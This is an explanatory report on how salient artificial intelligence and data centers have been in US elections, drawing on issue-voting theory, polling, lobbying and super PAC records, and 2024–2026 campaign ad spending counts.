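# Is AI a salient issue in US elections? The evidence from campaigns, money, news coverage and voters

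## What makes an issue salient, and how is that measured?

Artificial intelligence was a campaign issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, when voters chose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most of the country's governors. Candidates ran advertisements about it, AI investors and their critics funded rival political committees, and some towns and counties voted on data centers. Political scientists call an issue salient when it is on people's minds and affects their political choices, whichever side they take.

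Campaigns use AI as a tool and also talk about it as an issue, and only the second bears on salience. They use it, for example, to make deepfake videos of opponents and write fundraising emails. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university project that studies political advertising, counts ads made with AI, and found in one round of coding that 69 percent carried no notice that AI had been used. An ad that attacks an opponent's tax record with an AI-generated video is still about taxes, whereas one in which a farmer complains about the data center next door is about AI, or close to it. The two categories can overlap, as when a candidate promises to ban deepfake ads. A careless keyword search will also confuse them, because "this ad was made with AI" and "stop AI" both contain "AI."

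Data centers are large buildings full of computers. Many are now built to train and run AI models, and they use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. They matter politically because they are built in particular places. Although people can't easily vote against a chatbot, they can go to a county meeting about a building site.

The main AI dispute in Washington is over preemption, which means Congress passing a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Several states have written their own AI rules, and a company that sells one product in fifty states would rather follow one light national rule than fifty different ones. People who want stricter rules reply that Congress has nothing to replace the state rules with. Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation by early 2026, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group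 Public Citizen. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules on December 11, 2025, after Senator Ted Cruz had failed to get a similar provision through Congress (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law the way an act of Congress can, so both camps have a reason to care who is elected to Congress. Of the two big networks of AI political committees, Leading the Future favors a single light national rule and Public First favors stricter ones.

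### Salience and opinion

A voter can detest data centers and still vote on the price of groceries. The standard model of issue voting makes this precise. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a working paper that the journal *Electoral Studies* published in revised form in 2005, sets the model out. Each voter holds a position on every issue and compares it with the politician's position. In its simplest form:

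U = a + B × (b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …)

U is how much the voter likes the politician, S is the voter's position on an issue, and Q is the politician's. The constant a is a starting level, and B is a negative number, so support falls as the distance between their positions grows. The b's are weights that add up to 1 for each voter. They represent salience in the sense that matters for elections, while the S's represent opinion.

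Suppose a voter puts a weight of 0.9 on prices and 0.1 on data centers, and measures their distance from each candidate on a scale of 0 to 10. Candidate A is 2 points away on prices and 9 points away on data centers, for a total of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7. Candidate B agrees with the voter completely on data centers but is 5 points away on prices, for a total of 4.5. The voter picks A, whose view of data centers is nearly the opposite of the voter's own. B wins the vote only if the weight on data centers rises above 0.25.

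Nobody can observe these weights directly, and asking people how important each issue is to them has worked poorly. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested importance questions that the National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters, had added in 1979 and 1980. If the questions worked, the issues people rated as important should have predicted their votes better than the rest. Instead, the new questions added little or nothing, whatever the question format, sample or coding scheme. Wlezien also reports that when people sort issues into "very," "somewhat," "slightly" and "not" important, the answers barely distinguish one issue from another. So a poll in which half the voters in a state call AI "important" may not show that AI has much effect on their votes.

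### Issue publics

The average weight voters give an issue can hide a small group that gives it far more weight. The political scientist Philip Converse called such a group an issue public, a segment of voters with settled attitudes on one topic. In *Government policy and citizen passion*, Krosnick (1990) reported that members of an issue public think about the issue often, see the candidates as far apart on it, choose between presidential candidates based on it, and seldom change their minds. He also found that most Americans belong to very few issue publics, and that which ones they belong to depends on their interests, social identities and values.

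This is in tension with Niemi and Bartels, who found almost no evidence of differential weighting. Part of the explanation may be that if only a few percent of a sample vote on an issue, they will barely affect the fit of a model that covers everyone. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) lend this some support in *Issue Publics*, which used a new method for identifying issue publics and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more particularistic than earlier scholars had presumed. For AI, being particularistic could mean that there are almost no "AI voters" in general, but that some people vote on one proposed data center or on what a chatbot said to their child.

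### How an issue gets onto people's minds

Agenda-setting is the idea that the news has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think of them. The founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), is based on interviews with 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. None had firmly decided how to vote. Each named the two or three main things they thought the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw also collected the newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that served the town, and sorted both the stories and the voters' answers into 15 categories. They graded each story by prominence, counting a television item as "major" if it ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories.

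The emphasis on issues in major news items correlated almost perfectly with the voters' own list of issues, at 0.967, and the correlation for minor items was 0.979. Voters' lists also tended to match the news as a whole better than the news about their favored party, as they did in 18 of 24 comparisons.

McCombs and Shaw did not take this as proof, and it isn't. The correlations are based on only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights). Editors and voters could also both have been reacting to the war and riots of 1968, with neither following the other. If the hypothesis is right, heavy coverage of AI could make it matter more to how people vote without changing anyone's opinion of it.

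### The trouble with "most important problem"

The oldest measure of salience is a question that Gallup (2026) still asks Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and researchers have long used the share who name an issue to measure its salience.

Wlezien objects that answers to the "most important problem" question combine how much an issue matters to a person with how far current conditions fall short of what that person wants. National security can be important in a safe decade without being a problem, and other issues can be problems of little importance. He multiplies the two quantities, and the "most important problem" is the issue with the highest product.

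For example, a hypothetical voter gives prices an importance of 0.9 and, in a bad year, a problem score of 1.0, for a product of 0.9. The same voter gives data centers an importance of 0.5 and a problem score of 0.9, for a product of 0.45, and so tells Gallup "prices." A year later, inflation has eased and the problem score for prices has fallen to 0.4, which lowers the product to 0.36. The voter now says "data centers," even though neither data centers nor the voter's view of them has changed.

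Wlezien found this pattern in Gallup's records. He compared yearly answers from 1973 to 2000 with two rough measures of how bad things were: an index of leading economic indicators, and the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. When the economy worsened, more people named the economy, and fewer named defense or anything else. The two measures accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in economic answers and a little under 60 percent for foreign affairs. They also accounted for about 68 percent of the variation in all the remaining answers, which would include AI, although neither measure is directly related to those issues. The series covers only 28 years, and two trends that drift together can look more closely related than they are, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction.

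Wlezien then tested whether mentions of defense measured its importance to the public. If they did, the public should have reacted more sharply to changes in the defense budget in years when many people named defense, but he found no such effect. The evidence for Congress and the president was only slightly better. After Wlezien removed the part of the answers that reflected how bad things were, their responsiveness to public opinion appeared to rise with mentions of defense, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

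Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the "most important problem" question doesn't fix its flaws. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two versions in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* and got strikingly similar answers. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, pointed out another ambiguity. Respondents may name the issue that matters most to them, or the one that seems to top the national agenda. In the 2005 British campaign, people with no special knowledge of the prominent issues often named them anyway.

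So a low figure for AI on this question is weak evidence that people don't care about it. In a year of high prices, it may only mean that people think prices are a bigger problem. It is rather better evidence about AI's effect on votes, because people also have to weigh issues against each other when they choose a candidate.

### Four gauges

None of the survey questions measures the weights cleanly, so it helps to look at behavior too, as Wlezien recommends. Four kinds of evidence are available for AI, and they come from different people with different motives.

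The issues campaigns pay to advertise on indicate what they expect to move voters. AdImpact, a commercial firm, records political ads, and the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) analyzes its data, for some purposes by searching ad transcripts for keywords. Results are usually reported as a share of airings, where one airing is one showing of one ad. An ad that spends three seconds on an issue counts the same as one that spends thirty, and since one ad can mention several issues, the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Shares of airings also differ from shares of spending, because a spot in a big city costs far more than one in a small market. Speeches and campaign websites can be studied too, but they cost little and so are weaker evidence of a campaign's priorities. All of these measures reflect what campaigns believe about voters, and those beliefs can be wrong.

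Organized interests show how much they care about an issue by spending money on it. In elections, much of that money passes through super PACs. These committees may accept unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, according to *Political Action Committees (PACs)* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law. They may not give to federal candidates or parties, and they must report their donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Most of their spending goes to independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines as communications that expressly urge people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate and are not coordinated with the candidate or a party. Each one appears in a public filing. An ad that warns of AI without unmistakably urging a vote for or against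 someone is not an independent expenditure.

The filings record who paid and which candidate the money helped or hurt, but not what the ad was about. A committee with an AI agenda can lawfully spend every dollar on ads about crime. Spending therefore measures how salient AI is to donors, but is almost no evidence of how salient it is to voters.

Companies and other groups also lobby between elections, and anyone whose federal lobbying passes a threshold ($16,000 in a quarter for an organization with its own lobbyists) must file a quarterly report, according to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The report gives the quarter's total to the nearest $10,000, codes for the general subjects, a written description of the specific issues, and the lobbyists' names. The total covers all of the client's lobbying and isn't broken down by issue, and a firm can leave out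 the media fees for ads urging citizens to call their representatives. The Clerk has subject codes for tobacco, trucking and apparel but none for AI, so researchers have to search the written descriptions. That search finds a client who wrote "artificial intelligence" but misses one who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centers, a gap that Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge in their own count.

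The information in filed lobbying reports seems mostly sound. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, estimates that filers had paperwork to back up the income or expenses on 94 percent of reports. The law doesn't require the office to look for unreported lobbying.

Researchers can measure news coverage by searching an archive of stories, such as Media Cloud or GDELT, two large databases of online news. Counting stories that mention AI is easy, but on its own the count is nearly useless for measuring AI's salience in elections, because a story about a chip company's share price counts the same as one about a Senate race. A better measure would count only stories that treat AI as something at stake in an election, which requires someone to judge which stories qualify.

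The remaining measure is what voters themselves say in Gallup's monthly question, pre-election polls and exit polls, which survey people who have just voted. The results depend heavily on whether people choose from a list or answer in their own words. RePass, in *Measuring Issues*, argues that closed lists reflect what candidates and journalists are discussing, and that on most issues at least half of respondents, and often 60 to 70 percent, are guessing to avoid looking uninformed. Open questions avoid this but understate concern about new issues, because each person usually names only one or two things. A closed list that omits AI will show no concern about it, even if voters are concerned.

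The wording of a poll question can affect the result more than voters' opinions do. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people vote for mayor, and a company wants to build a data center there. When polled, 700 of them oppose it. When asked whether it is a major factor in their vote, 500 say yes, though most of them would say the same of taxes, schools and policing. When asked for the one thing that decided their vote, 10 name the data center. The same voters therefore produce figures of 70, 50 and 1 percent, depending on the question.

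If the town holds a referendum on the project, it loses 700 to 300, because the ballot covers only that issue and how much each voter cares about it compared with other issues doesn't affect the count. In the race for mayor, those 10 voters can change the result only if the race is close. If they all switch from the leader to the other candidate, a 520 to 480 lead shrinks to 510 to 490, but a 504 to 496 lead becomes a 506 to 494 loss.

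## How visible was AI in American elections before 2026?

AI was a very minor issue in the 2024 presidential race, the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It didn't come up when Joe Biden debated Donald Trump on June 27, as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding AI safety laws, complained that night. Kamala Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic nominee, raised it against Trump in their September 10 debate. Presidential nominees had never brought up the subject in their earlier debates against each other, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024).

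In the 2024 ABC News debate, Harris said the country should "win the race on AI, on quantum computing" against China. Trump answered that American manufacturers hardly made chips anymore. The exchange lasted a few seconds, according to Brice (2024) in *Kamala Harris attacks Donald Trump's tech trade plan during the debate*. The moderators asked nothing about AI, which the Center for AI Policy lamented in *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024).

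### Platforms, speeches and websites in 2024

The Republican Party (2024) opened its platform with twenty promises, none of them about AI. Later in the platform, it devoted two sentences to AI, promising to repeal Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and supporting AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." Among other things, the order required companies to report to the Commerce Department on the most powerful AI models they were developing.

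The Democrats wrote more, in a 92-page platform. The Center for AI Policy counted seven paragraphs on AI in *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), while the world affairs news outlet GZERO counted three mentions in *What do Democrats want for AI?* The Democrats wanted workers to have a voice in how employers use AI, more money for the government's AI Safety Institute, and a ban on voice impersonation. The Center complained that, apart from the ban, the proposals had no enforcement mechanism. Miller and Iyer (2024) compared the two platforms in *US Election* and judged that technology policy wasn't a major priority for the Democrats either.

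In her convention speech, Harris promised to lead the world "on space and artificial intelligence" so that America, not China, would win the century. Trump didn't mention AI in his, according to GZERO.

The nearest thing to a count for the rest of the field is the Center for AI Policy's *Stoplight Report* (2024). In late August 2024 the group checked the websites of both presidential tickets and of Senate candidates in battleground states or open-seat races, 30 candidates in all. Only four had even one clear position on AI, and most of the sites did not mention it. The group had an interest in finding that candidates neglected AI, but its test was easy to pass, since one specific proposal earned the top grade. Adding a line to a website takes almost no effort, so leaving AI out is fairly good evidence that nobody on the campaign thought voters were asking about it.

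### Ads

AI was not a leading issue in 2024 television ads either. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025), in *Understanding the Message(s)*, listed the ten issues that came up most often in each presidential campaign's ads and in each party's House and Senate ads. AI is on none of the lists, though they don't show whether it came up less often than the top ten issues. Trump mentioned the cost of living in 75 percent of his airings, and Harris mentioned taxes in 40 percent of hers.

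The tenth issue on each list appeared in roughly 10 to 16 percent of airings, so AI's absence shows only that its share was no higher than that. The lists also omit any topic outside the researchers' coding scheme. For example, the researchers had to go beyond their usual categories to learn how often Harris's side had mentioned democracy or Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, and for democracy they searched the transcripts. AI also wasn't among the eight key issues that the Wesleyan Media Project (2024) tracked during the campaign.

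The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that Democrats and their allies ran just two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024, compared with ads in more than 130 races in 2026. The advocacy group campaigns against large technology companies and published the figure to persuade Democrats to keep attacking them. The search it describes goes back only to July 2026, so the two numbers may come from different methods. Two also seems low if it includes the 2020 primaries, when Elizabeth Warren and Andrew Yang both emphasized the power or profits of technology companies. And an ad about Big Tech may have nothing to do with AI. The figure is best taken as a sign that Democrats rarely advertised about Big Tech in those years.

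### Deepfakes and polls

In 2024, people mostly discussed AI as a tool for cheating. In January, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a synthetic version of Biden's voice, which a New Orleans street magician had made in 20 minutes for about a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. The expected flood of AI misinformation didn't come, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The most widespread falsehoods, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, didn't depend on AI.

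Journalists still gave the subject a lot of space. *Part V*, from the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, collected about 46,000 American news articles from 2024 that contained a term for AI, a term for fakery and a term for the election. "Trump" alone counted as an election term, so the total is generous. The search covered only stories about deception, so it can't show how this coverage compared with coverage of AI policy.

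The Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reported that a majority of Americans were highly concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the candidates. In the July 2024 poll of 1,161 voters that Miller and Iyer describe, 61 percent wanted the government to regulate AI more and 8 percent wanted it to regulate less, but Miller and Iyer thought technology policy was unlikely to sway many votes. AI was never a leading answer to Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem in 2023 or 2024, when the top answers were the government, immigration, the economy and inflation.

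### November 2025

In 2025, New Jersey and Virginia elected governors, and Georgia filled two seats on its Public Service Commission, which sets rates for the state's largest electric utility. Democrats won all four contests. Storrow (2025), in *How rising energy prices fueled Democratic victories*, called it "the electricity election." Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, saw an early sign of a possible sleeper issue for 2026, "the politics of AI infrastructure."

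In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. She also backed legislation to make data centers help pay for modernizing the grid. Her Republican opponent, Jack Ciattarelli, wanted to attract more data centers and build natural gas plants to supply them, according to a pre-election report in Fortune (2025). New Jersey belongs to PJM, a 13-state regional power market where costs had reached record highs two years running. Demand from data centers caused much of the increase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Election Shocks Underscore Power Bills as New Political Risk* (2025).

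Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Abigail Spanberger ran for governor there on an "Affordable Virginia" plan and said technology companies should pay their "fair share" for power. Her opponent, Winsome Earle-Sears, supported more data centers and blamed Democratic clean-energy mandates for rising costs. Upswing Research & Strategy's *NJ/VA Post-Election Survey* (2025) covered 600 voters in each state. Respondents reported voting 57 to 43 percent for Spanberger in Virginia and 56 to 43 percent for Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey's governor's race.

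Democrats also flipped 13 seats in Virginia's House of Delegates. One of the winners had campaigned on curbing the spread of data centers in Loudoun County and the outer suburbs of Washington, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Climate Power's *ICYMI*. This was the clearest case in 2025 of a candidate campaigning mainly on data centers. Another of the 13 told the AP that her campaign greeted voters "at the point of purchase" because that's when prices hurt most, according to WHYY's *Voters in Virginia and New Jersey send a message*. Because Democrats gained across the state, it's hard to say whether the Loudoun candidate would have won without the data center issue.

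The most lopsided result was in Georgia, where Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson each took about 62 or 63 percent against Republican incumbents, according to Particle.news' *Georgia Voters Flip Two PSC Seats Over Rising Power Bills, Data-Center Strain*. They became the first Democrats on the five-member Public Service Commission since 2007. Hubbard accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" rate increases and complained of "sweetheart deals" for big technology companies. According to AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), Georgia Power's bills had gone up six times in two years, to about $175 a month for a typical household, and the company was proposing to spend $15 billion on new generating capacity, mostly for data centers.

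The Republicans pointed to a three-year freeze in base rates that they had approved in July, and warned that environmental mandates from Democrats would raise electricity bills. A post-election report in Fortune (2025) quotes a woman who voted because she was unhappy with Georgia Power, although she bought her electricity from a cooperative.

A lawsuit alleging voter discrimination had pushed Georgia's utility commission election into 2025, when it was the only statewide contest on the ballot, according to E&E News' *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections* (2026). Early-voting turnout lagged in key Republican areas, though Democrats also won easily among people who voted on Election Day.

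### AI, power prices or Trump?

In the pledges that reporters quoted, candidates talked about bills, rates and data centers. The term "AI" mostly came from the reporters, who used it to explain why companies were building so many data centers. Goldman admitted that no exit polls showed whether people had data centers in mind when they voted. Many voters also lacked strong views on data centers, which one would expect them to have if AI had been the voting issue. In the Upswing survey, 52 percent of New Jersey voters were neutral about data centers or had never heard of them. Data centers were better known in Virginia, where 39 percent of voters had an unfavorable view and 30 percent a favorable one, but only 18 percent had a very unfavorable view.

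Voters cared much more about electricity bills, although how much depends on the question, as in the hypothetical town with the data center. Four polls of New Jersey voters, all from the campaign or just after it, show how far the figure can move:

| What New Jersey voters were answering | Share naming utility costs |
|---|---|
| How important affordable utility rates were to their vote | 81% "very important" |
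| Whether utility bills were a major problem | about 60% |
| Which two everyday costs worried them most | 52% |
| What the state's top problem was | 5% |

The 81 percent comes from Rutgers' *Nearly Unanimous, Voters Say Cost of Living, Taxes and Economy*, and the 5 percent comes from the same polling center's *Majority of Voters Cite Taxes or Affordability as New Jersey's Top Problems*, a Rutgers-Eagleton Poll. The 60 percent comes from the AP Voter Poll, as reported in WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025), and the 52 percent comes from Upswing. When voters had to name one problem, 36 percent said taxes and 21 percent said affordability in general.

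The exit poll is a bigger problem for the electricity story, because Ciattarelli won the New Jersey voters who called electricity a major problem (CBS News, 2025). If they were about 60 percent of the electorate and he took just over half of them, Sherrill must have won about two-thirds of everyone else to finish where she did. One plausible reason for his lead among voters concerned about electricity is that Democrats had held the governor's office for eight years, so people angry about their bills had some reason to blame Sherrill's party. Her promise of a freeze may have limited her losses among those voters, but the exit poll can't show whether it did.

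In a survey of 602 New Jersey voters by Hart Research for Groundwork Action, a progressive group, 55 percent said Sherrill's utility proposals made them more likely to support her (Owens, Garin and Davenport, 2025, *New Jersey exit poll results find Trump and affordability dominate*). The question probably measured how much people liked Sherrill, so it is weak evidence for the electricity reading. In the same survey, 57 percent said the same of her child care proposals, even though only 1 percent of New Jersey voters in the Upswing survey had put child care among their two most worrying costs.

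When Hart asked Sherrill's voters for their most important issues, 57 percent chose opposing Trump's agenda, 45 percent chose prices and 43 percent chose health care. In the ABC News exit poll that KVNU reported, about half of Virginia voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the state, and about two in ten said health care. Democrats won Virginia and New Jersey by similar margins, although electricity prices had risen much faster in New Jersey. Household prices in Virginia had risen by about 3 percent in a year, less than half the national average increase, while rates in New Jersey had jumped by as much as 20 percent that summer.

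Power prices are too narrow an explanation for the governors' races, where voters mostly cited opposition to Trump and general anger about prices. The explanation fits Georgia better, because the office on the ballot there regulates electricity and little else. One Georgia voter, Rebecca Mekonnen, told the AP that "more affordable pricing" was the main thing she wanted.

Data centers do raise some people's electricity bills, so people who vote on prices can be voting on AI's side effects without realizing it. Analysts also blamed storm-proofing, grid repairs and natural gas prices for higher bills. Campaigns had a practical reason to single out data centers, since it is easier to campaign against a company than against the cost of replacing old wires. By the weekend after the vote, the AP had listed California, Georgia, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas as states where the same fight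 could matter in the midterms.

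## How often did 2026 campaign ads mention AI and data centers?

Only a handful of campaign ads mentioned data centers in January 2026, but more than 160 did in August. By the end of October, campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on data center ads for the general election, about 3 or 4 percent of ad spending during the fall campaign. Other published totals range from $3 million to $60 million, and they differ mostly because they cover different ads.

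### Who counted what

Three of the five main counts use AdImpact's recordings. The narrowest, in AdImpact's late-August blog post *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), covers broadcast television ads that AdImpact's reviewers gave the data center label. Reviewers attach up to three issue labels to each ad. NPR searched AdImpact's data for ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, House and Senate, according to *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), MPR News' republished copy of the NPR story. Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026), published by Axios three days before the vote, has the largest total, which AdImpact provided and which covers only the general election.

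The other two counts come from different records. The Absecon Group, a public affairs firm, looked for candidates who ran data center ads on Meta's and Google's platforms (Greenwood 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*). The Tech Oversight Project searched the closed captions of broadcast television and radio, plus Meta's and Google's public ad libraries, for terms such as "data center," "big tech" and "surveillance."

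| Ads covered | Offices | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast TV ads with AdImpact's data center label | All | To late August | 15,000 airings, $7.6 million |
| Ads mentioning data centers (NPR) | Governor, House, Senate | January to August | Over $45 million |
| Data center ads (AdImpact for Axios) | Federal and state, including at least one legislative race | General election, to October 31 | $173 million |
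| Candidates' Meta and Google ads mentioning data centers (Absecon) | All, down to city council | 2026, to late September | 717 campaigns, $3.26 million |
| Ads about data centers, Big Tech, surveillance or children's safety online (Tech Oversight) | Governor, House, Senate | July 1 to October 30 | 136 races, $60 million |

### Why the totals differ

NPR's $45 million is about six times AdImpact's $7.6 million, though both figures come from the same firm's data and cover almost the same months. Part of the gap is probably because the $7.6 million covers only broadcast television. Broadcast took about 46 percent of ad spending in House, Senate and governor's races up to August 9, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). If data center ads had the usual mix of media, $7.6 million on broadcast would mean about $17 million overall. NPR doesn't say which media its total covers, but even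 if it covers all of them, it is 2.7 times that estimate, so the difference in media would explain only part of the gap.

The rest of the gap comes from ads that mention data centers but aren't about them. In Florida, a committee supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor, paid over $2.5 million, according to NPR, to air an ad that promised to protect families from data centers "that jack up utility rates." The committee isn't on AdImpact's list of the top spenders on data center ads, even though the top spender listed, Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Ohio, spent $2.4 million. Either much of the committee's money went to media other than broadcast or AdImpact's reviewers gave the ad other labels, such as taxes or the cost of living.

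The party split also depends on the definition. In NPR's count, Republicans spent over $22 million and Democrats over $21 million, but Democrats accounted for 73 percent of the spending on AdImpact's labeled ads. The general election total was even more lopsided, with $140 million from Democrats, $28 million from Republicans and $5 million from independents.

More than half of the Republican money that NPR counted for ads mentioning data centers went into Georgia, where Republicans were competing for the nomination for governor. NPR counted $12.8 million of these ads in that contest, more than in any other race. Six of the ads there urged voters not to back Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones and used data centers as evidence of his alleged corruption. Jones lost a June runoff to Rick Jackson, a health care billionaire, and the spending stopped once the primary was over. The ads are evidence that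 Republican strategists thought the subject would hurt an opponent, but not that the party campaigned on it against Democrats.

Absecon's total is small because digital ads are cheap and because it left out outside groups. Most of the 717 campaigns spent less than $500 each on data center ads, while the top five spent 43 percent of the total. Brown's campaign spent the most, $437,238. The number of campaigns is more useful than the total for measuring how far the subject had spread, since it includes candidates for county commissions and city councils who could not afford television ads. Of the 685 campaigns that took a clear position, 636 criticized data centers or called for more regulation, and 10 defended them.

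Greenwood lists 342 Democratic campaigns, 236 Republican and 58 others. Those figures add up to 636, not 717, so they probably cover only the campaigns that criticized data centers. If so, Republicans accounted for 37 percent of the candidates who criticized data centers online but only 16 percent of the money in the general election. Many Republicans seem to have been willing to talk about data centers as long as it cost very little.

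The Tech Oversight Project's $60 million figure is the hardest to use. It covers other subjects besides data centers, so it should be larger than AdImpact's total, but it is less than half of what AdImpact reports for Democrats' data center ads alone. The group attributes the figure to "some estimates" and doesn't explain the methods behind them. It also had no access to AdImpact's data, and the broadcast monitoring service it used doesn't record streaming television. The group campaigns against large technology companies and had no reason to understate the total, so the low figure more likely reflects poor data than caution.

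Its count of races is better documented, because the group's staff reviewed the matches and kept a copy of each ad. They found the theme in 100 House races, 17 Senate races and 19 governor's races. Ads on the Democratic side used it in 125 of those races and ads on the Republican side in 28, so both sides must have used it in about 17, including seven governor's races. The theme appeared in all the governor's races and 86 percent of the Senate races that the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates how competitive races are, called toss-ups.

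The figure is weak evidence that the party made AI central to its campaign, because the threshold was low. A race counted if it had one qualifying ad, whether that ad ran once or 5,000 times, and the ad did not have to concern AI. One example in the group's report was an ad that tied Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, to billionaire Trump donors such as Elon Musk. Competitive races also have more ads on every subject, so almost any theme would appear in a higher proportion of toss-ups than of safe seats.

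### What share of the ad money was it?

The simplest calculation divides the $173 million by everything that advertisers spent. Ad spending for the cycle passed $7 billion in late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so data center ads took:

173 ÷ 7,000 = 2.5 percent

This understates how much of the fall campaign concerned data centers. The $7 billion goes back to January 2025 and so includes the governor's races in New Jersey and Virginia and more than a year of primaries, while the $173 million covers only the general election. The Wesleyan Media Project had put the total at $2.98 billion on August 9. Subtracting that leaves about $4.02 billion for the eleven weeks that followed, and the share becomes:

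173 ÷ 4,020 = 4.3 percent

The dates now match better, but the $173 million and Wesleyan's total cover different offices. Wesleyan's August total covered the House, the Senate and governors, and its October total appears to cover the same three. AdImpact's final figures for those offices, given in Greenwood (2026), *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, support this because they add up to about $8.4 billion. The $173 million includes at least one state legislative race, and probably many other races that Wesleyan leaves out.

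Using totals for all offices removes that problem. Katz (2026) reports in *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion* that AdImpact's total for all offices, including time reserved but not yet used, reached $11.21 billion in the last week of October. The total was about $5.75 billion at the end of August, so it grew by $5.46 billion, and $173 million is 3.2 percent of that. This method has its own mismatch, because the $173 million includes some money spent before September, which raises the share, while the $11.21 billion includes reserved time, which lowers it. The two methods give about 3 or 4 percent.

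Several things could move that figure:

- If a quarter of the $173 million went to local and state legislative races, the share in races for the House, the Senate and governor would fall from 4.3 to 3.2 percent.
- The general election begins when a state's primary ends, which in Ohio was in May. If $20 million of the total came before August 9, the share after that date would be 3.8 percent.
- Some states held primaries after August 9. Florida's was on August 18. Leaving out that spending would raise the share.
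- Axios doesn't explain whether AdImpact counted ads about data centers or every ad that mentioned them.

The share depends most on which ads count as data center ads. Through August, ads that mentioned data centers may have cost 2.7 times as much in total as ads mainly about them. If the $173 million includes passing mentions and the same ratio applies, about $64 million went to ads mainly about data centers, or 1.6 percent of the ad money after August 9. That is only a plausible low figure, because the ratio is a rough estimate and ads may have become more focused on data centers as the election approached.

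The parties also differed widely in the share of their ad money they spent on data centers, which the national average doesn't show. Democrats and their allies paid for about 48 percent of the cycle's partisan advertising, according to AdImpact's totals in Greenwood. If they also paid for 48 percent of the $4.02 billion, their $140 million on data centers was about 7 percent of their spending, and the Republicans' $28 million was a little over 1 percent of theirs. A Democratic voter in a contested state might reasonably have thought data centers were a regular subject of the campaign, while a Republican voter who saw mostly Republican ads would not have.

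AdImpact's August post originally gave a much smaller share, 0.25 percent of "all issue-tagged spending," which implies a total of about $3 billion. But broadcast spending in House, Senate and governor's races was only about $1.36 billion by August 9, so the larger total probably either included more than broadcast ads or counted an ad's cost once for each of its issue labels. The $7.6 million is 0.56 percent of $1.36 billion. A later version of the post omits the percentage.

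AdImpact counted 5,100 airings of data center ads in July and 7,100 in August before the month was over. It also counted 567,000 political ads of all kinds on broadcast stations in August, 42 percent more than in July, which implies about 399,000 for July. Data center ads therefore made up about 1.3 percent of airings in both months, though August's share would be somewhat higher with its last days included. Most of the growth that AdImpact called a "quiet boom" came from the general increase in advertising before an election. Data center ads' share seems to have risen more after August, although nobody has published monthly figures using a single definition that would confirm it.

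### Data centers compared with other issues

The Wesleyan Media Project ranks issues by their share of airings, not dollars, after people have watched the television ads and recorded the issues mentioned. Its fullest tables for 2026 run from January 2025 to August 2 and list the top 15 issues for each party in each chamber. These are the figures for some familiar issues:

| Share of airings mentioning the issue | Democrats, Senate | Republicans, Senate | Democrats, House | Republicans, House |
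|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 28.6% | 37.7% | 26.0% | 40.2% |
| Cost of living | 28.2% | 10.0% | 36.2% | 19.4% |
| Health care | 24.5% | 12.5% | 34.6% | not in top 15 |
| Energy policy | 14.8% | not in top 15 | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Abortion | 4.6% | 1.9% | 15.0% | 2.9% |
| Lowest issue in the top 15 | 11.5% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 9.0% |

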